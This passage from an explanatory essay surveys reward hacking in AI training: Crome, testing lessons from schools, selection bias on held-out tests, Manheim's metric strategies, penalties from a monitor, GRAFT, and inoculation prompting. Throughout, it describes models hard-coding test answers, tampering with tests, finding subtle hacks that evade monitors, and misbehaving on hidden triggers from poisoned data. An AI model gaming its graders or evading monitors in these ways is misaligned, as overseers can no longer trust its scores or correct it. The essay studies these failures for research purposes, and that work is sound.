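On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the best version of Crome was right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 per cent for an earlier method for removing misleading cues. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. On difficult conversations, Crome barely beat the earlier method in one design and did worse in several others. Its accuracy also fell by about a fifth when the researchers reworded the text or added irrelevant material, only slightly less than the earlier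 method's did.

Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to pick the best of up to 32 answers. With 32 to choose from, another model acting as judge preferred Crome's choice in 45 per cent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22 per cent. This is encouraging, but it only tests how well Crome selects from answers already written. Training a language model to score well on Crome would be a harder test, because the model could develop new kinds of answer that exploit Crome's remaining errors.

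Crome still needs the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues proved necessary, and it relies on a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer good. If that model identified agreement with the user as one of those qualities, Crome would train the reward model to score flattery higher. Crome's theoretical guarantee also assumes that each rewrite changes one quality and leaves the others alone, which real rewrites only approximate.

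### One test to reward and another to measure

Widening the tasks is the natural remedy for the 10 points, but it conflicts with the developer's wish for a stable test to compare this month's model with last month's. Schools have the same conflict. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argued that a single test can't be used both to reward teachers and to measure what pupils know, because the two uses require opposite designs.

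A test that measures progress from year to year has to repeat some questions and keep its formats much the same. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. This is good practice when nothing depends on the scores, but it gives teachers material for coaching once their jobs depend on those scores.

Neal's example is the American accountants' licensing exam, whose organisers insisted that the standard for passing never changed. The pass rate on the regulation section rose from just over 40 per cent in 2005 to more than 50 per cent in 2010. In 2011 the organisers changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered in 2012. Accounting courses are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly. Neal thought that test-preparation companies had learned the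 old format and then had to start again with the new one.

He proposed two separate systems. A conventional test with no consequences for teachers would measure achievement. A second test, with new questions in varied and unpredictable formats, would decide rewards. Its results would not be comparable from year to year, but the state could still use them to rank pupils against others who had started at a similar level, and reward the teachers whose pupils ranked highest. Some professors already do something similar by writing a new exam every year and grading it on a curve.

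This carries over well to AI training. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the tasks can change in difficulty and format from week to week without a common scale. A separate evaluation can stay the same, as long as its results never affect training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments with this arrangement. To study hacking, the researchers rewarded models through a deliberately exploitable grader and used a strict one only to audit the results.

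Varied tasks also have limits. A wider range of programming problems won't help if the model can edit all their tests. If one easy trick passes every kind of task, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on scoring rules applies, and adding tasks changes little.

### How selection uses up a held-out test

A developer can spoil an evaluation without training on a single one of its tasks. Suppose the evaluation has 400 tasks, and the developer has 20 versions of the coding model, each of which would pass 66 per cent of the whole intended range. Luck in which tasks appear and how each attempt goes will typically move a score by

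√(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

If the luck is independent across versions, the best score among the 20 will average 70.4 per cent, about 1.87 times this error above the true level. The developer picks that version and announces 70 per cent, although it is no better than the other 19. This is the regressional failure from the basketball example. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so choosing among them would usually inflate the score less.

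But it grows when the selection is repeated. The developer may keep the training settings that produced the winner, make 20 new versions from them and choose again. After many rounds, the settings are tuned to those 400 tasks, even though no version has trained on them. The developer's own choices carry information about the evaluation back into the model, whereas in the accountants' exam the preparation companies learned the format from one year to the next.

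The developer therefore needs at least two sets of tasks outside training, one for choosing between versions and another that plays no part in the choice. Running the chosen version once on the second set gives an unbiased estimate, which in this example would be about 66 per cent. If the developer dislikes the result and chooses another version, the second set has become part of the selection and needs replacing.

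A model can score lower on a protected test without having got worse. *LeakBench* (2026) tested AI agents that build statistical models to predict what will happen to patients. Some agents used information that a doctor would not have at the time of the prediction. Removing this leakage lowered a standard measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.86 to 0.78. The difference had come from the leaked information rather than from skill. Rules in the prompt alone did not reliably prevent the leakage, but one agent removed the serious leaks once a checker identified the information at fault and the repairs needed.

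### Four ways to make a metric harder to game

Keeping an evaluation hidden is one of several general strategies in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). The table lists four of them, with the drawbacks Manheim expected when people are being judged.

| Strategy | Why gaming becomes harder | Cost in fairness | Cost in clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a metric they don't know | They can't check how others judged them | If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards seem arbitrary |
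| Randomisation | A trick may not count this time | Similar work can earn different rewards | Random weights match the goal less well |
| Diversification | A trick for one metric may not work on the others | Depends on the metrics and their weights | People may not know what to concentrate on |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Nobody knows in advance which trick will pay | Whoever chooses can favour friends | Feedback comes late |

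Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated use, because people learn something about what earned a reward each time they receive one. Manheim therefore recommended secret metrics mainly for a single use. He suggested limiting the discretion in the last strategy by publishing the possible measures beforehand and deciding only their weights afterwards. Someone outside the organisation could decide the weights, or the organisation could announce a lottery in advance.

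A school district might reasonably reject some of these strategies as unfair to teachers. A developer has less reason to worry about fairness to a model in training, but clear scores still matter. If scores are random or conflicting, the same good program may be rewarded one day and not the next, and the model needs more examples to learn from.

Secrecy also protects a test less in training than in a classroom. A teacher can't prepare students for a hidden test without seeing it, but a training algorithm can adapt to one unseen, because it makes whatever earns the reward more common. If hidden test cases count towards the reward, they will discourage programs that store only the visible answers, so they are useful as part of the training signal. But training will gradually exploit any weakness that the hidden cases share, which makes them unsuitable as an independent audit.

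Manheim also recommended "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could cheat a metric before introducing it. The hack agent does this automatically. It's probably the easiest of these ideas for a developer to use, because an agent can attack a grader thousands of times before training begins, whereas a district can't first try out a bonus on thousands of teachers.

### Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches

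A developer can also use a second model as a monitor, and take away the reward when the monitor detects a hack. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds half the time. The monitor catches a crude hack 90 per cent of the time and a subtle one 20 per cent of the time, and every undetected pass earns 1 point. The average rewards are then

honest attempt = 0.5

crude hack = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

subtle hack = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

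The monitor has made the crude hack a bad choice, but the subtle hack still gets more reward than honest work. Training will therefore favour the subtle hack if the model happens to produce it, and a model with information about how the monitor works may search for it. The monitor may then detect less and less hacking as hacking increases. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* likewise warns that training against a monitor could produce evasive behaviour, and that researchers have little general understanding of how to use monitors well in training.

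*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method designed to avoid this problem. When the monitor flags an attempt, that attempt can change only a designated set of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the developer removes after training. In the experiments, this prevented reward hacks, including some that the monitors could not detect, presumably because the undetected hacks relied on much the same learned habits as the detected ones. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

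### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions instead of the score. If a training signal will reward cheating, the developer asks the model to cheat during training and leaves that request out afterwards, hoping the model will learn to cheat only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. Ordinary training taught the model to do the same. When each training prompt asked for a program that worked only on the visible test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs under ordinary instructions. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training. Although every training example was a cheat, the model had apparently still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

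The method also worked on a non-causal feature. In one set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned the ambience had a high rating. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on ambience later. Unlike with Crome, the developer has to know which feature is misleading. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Prompts that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to work better, but Anthropic notes that the relationship is noisy and that longer training sometimes weakens the protection.

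Later studies applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where the model finds the hacks itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every task when the prompt hinted at the loophole, but hardly ever once the hint was removed. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to hack, but otherwise misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. They also tried training a model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to describe hacking favourably, yet after learning to hack it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents.

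The main objection is that inoculation may hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could pass standard safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the ones from training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour. The effect shrank but did not disappear when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how leading companies train.

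Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. In one training set, a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model trained on it gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Ordinary words can act as triggers too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a misalignment score of 0.21 under the usual prompt and 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, a common programming term for an isolated place to run code. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back. Prompts that put the model into an internal state like the one from training were more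 likely to do so. A developer who checks only for similar phrases could therefore miss some triggers.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by setting aside a small group of examples they were confident contained no bad behaviour, repeating these under varied ordinary prompts, and inoculating the rest. The models showed the bad behaviour less often when nobody had asked for it, and they kept more of what they were supposed to learn. Treating a bad example as clean did much more damage than inoculating a clean one, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it.

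Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English request with an invented word that users can't type, and removed it from the model's vocabulary after training. One model had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When it was inoculated in English, users who typed the request got misaligned answers to 32 per cent of general questions, compared with 0.1 per cent when the invented word was used for inoculation. The method also worked on reward hacks, but failed on flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes concluded that it makes the behaviour inaccessible without deleting it, and attackers with access to a model's parameters could recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models.

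Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes. It's a sensible backup, since no developer will find every gap in a grader, but it doesn't make the score a better measure. In the coding example, an inoculated model could still score 80 per cent on the training tests and 66 per cent on fresh tasks, and it would learn little about solving the problems it had passed by cheating.

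*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The drop could come from better graders, a change in what models learn about cheating, or hacks that are harder to detect. To distinguish these explanations, testers would have to give the models tasks with new kinds of loopholes and inspect the finished work closely.

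### When a weaker signal does more harm

The many ways a training signal can fail may not justify training much less on scores, because institutions that relied less on targets often did no better. The longest hospital waits grew in Scotland, which did not adopt England's targets, and England's four-hour target probably saved lives despite the unnecessary admissions it caused.

In the coding example, suppose the developer replaces the tests with a vague signal that is hard to game, and the pass rate rises only from 60 to 63 per cent, both on the training tests and on fresh tasks. The gap between the two has closed, but the model solves 63 per cent of users' tasks when it could have solved 66. Anyone who judged training by the gap would still call it a success.

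Strong remedies can have the same drawback. Africa and Holmes compared their method with GRAFT on short programming problems. For one model, GRAFT reduced the share of stored answers to 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for the invented word. But the model trained with GRAFT wrote correct programs only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the invented word. The loss was much smaller for another model, so it isn't inevitable.

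Manheim suggested limiting the pressure on a metric, for example by rewarding people for reaching a standard rather than for every further point. That can reduce the incentive to cheat, but people may stop improving once they reach the standard. When the law capped crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews close to the cap. He also thought organisations should sometimes keep a flawed metric only as a warning sign, with no reward attached, and that a bad measure can be worse than none.

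For the coding model, the pass rate on fresh tasks is a better basis for the decision than the size of the gap. The developer should secure the grader first, because this takes little work and keeps all 6 points of real improvement. Widening the tasks may slow the rise on the training tests, which is acceptable if the fresh-task score does not fall. It is harder to choose between a model that passes 66 per cent but has learned to tamper with its tests and one that passes 63 per cent and has not. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that the tampering may spread to other behaviour, and the pass rate does not measure that harm.
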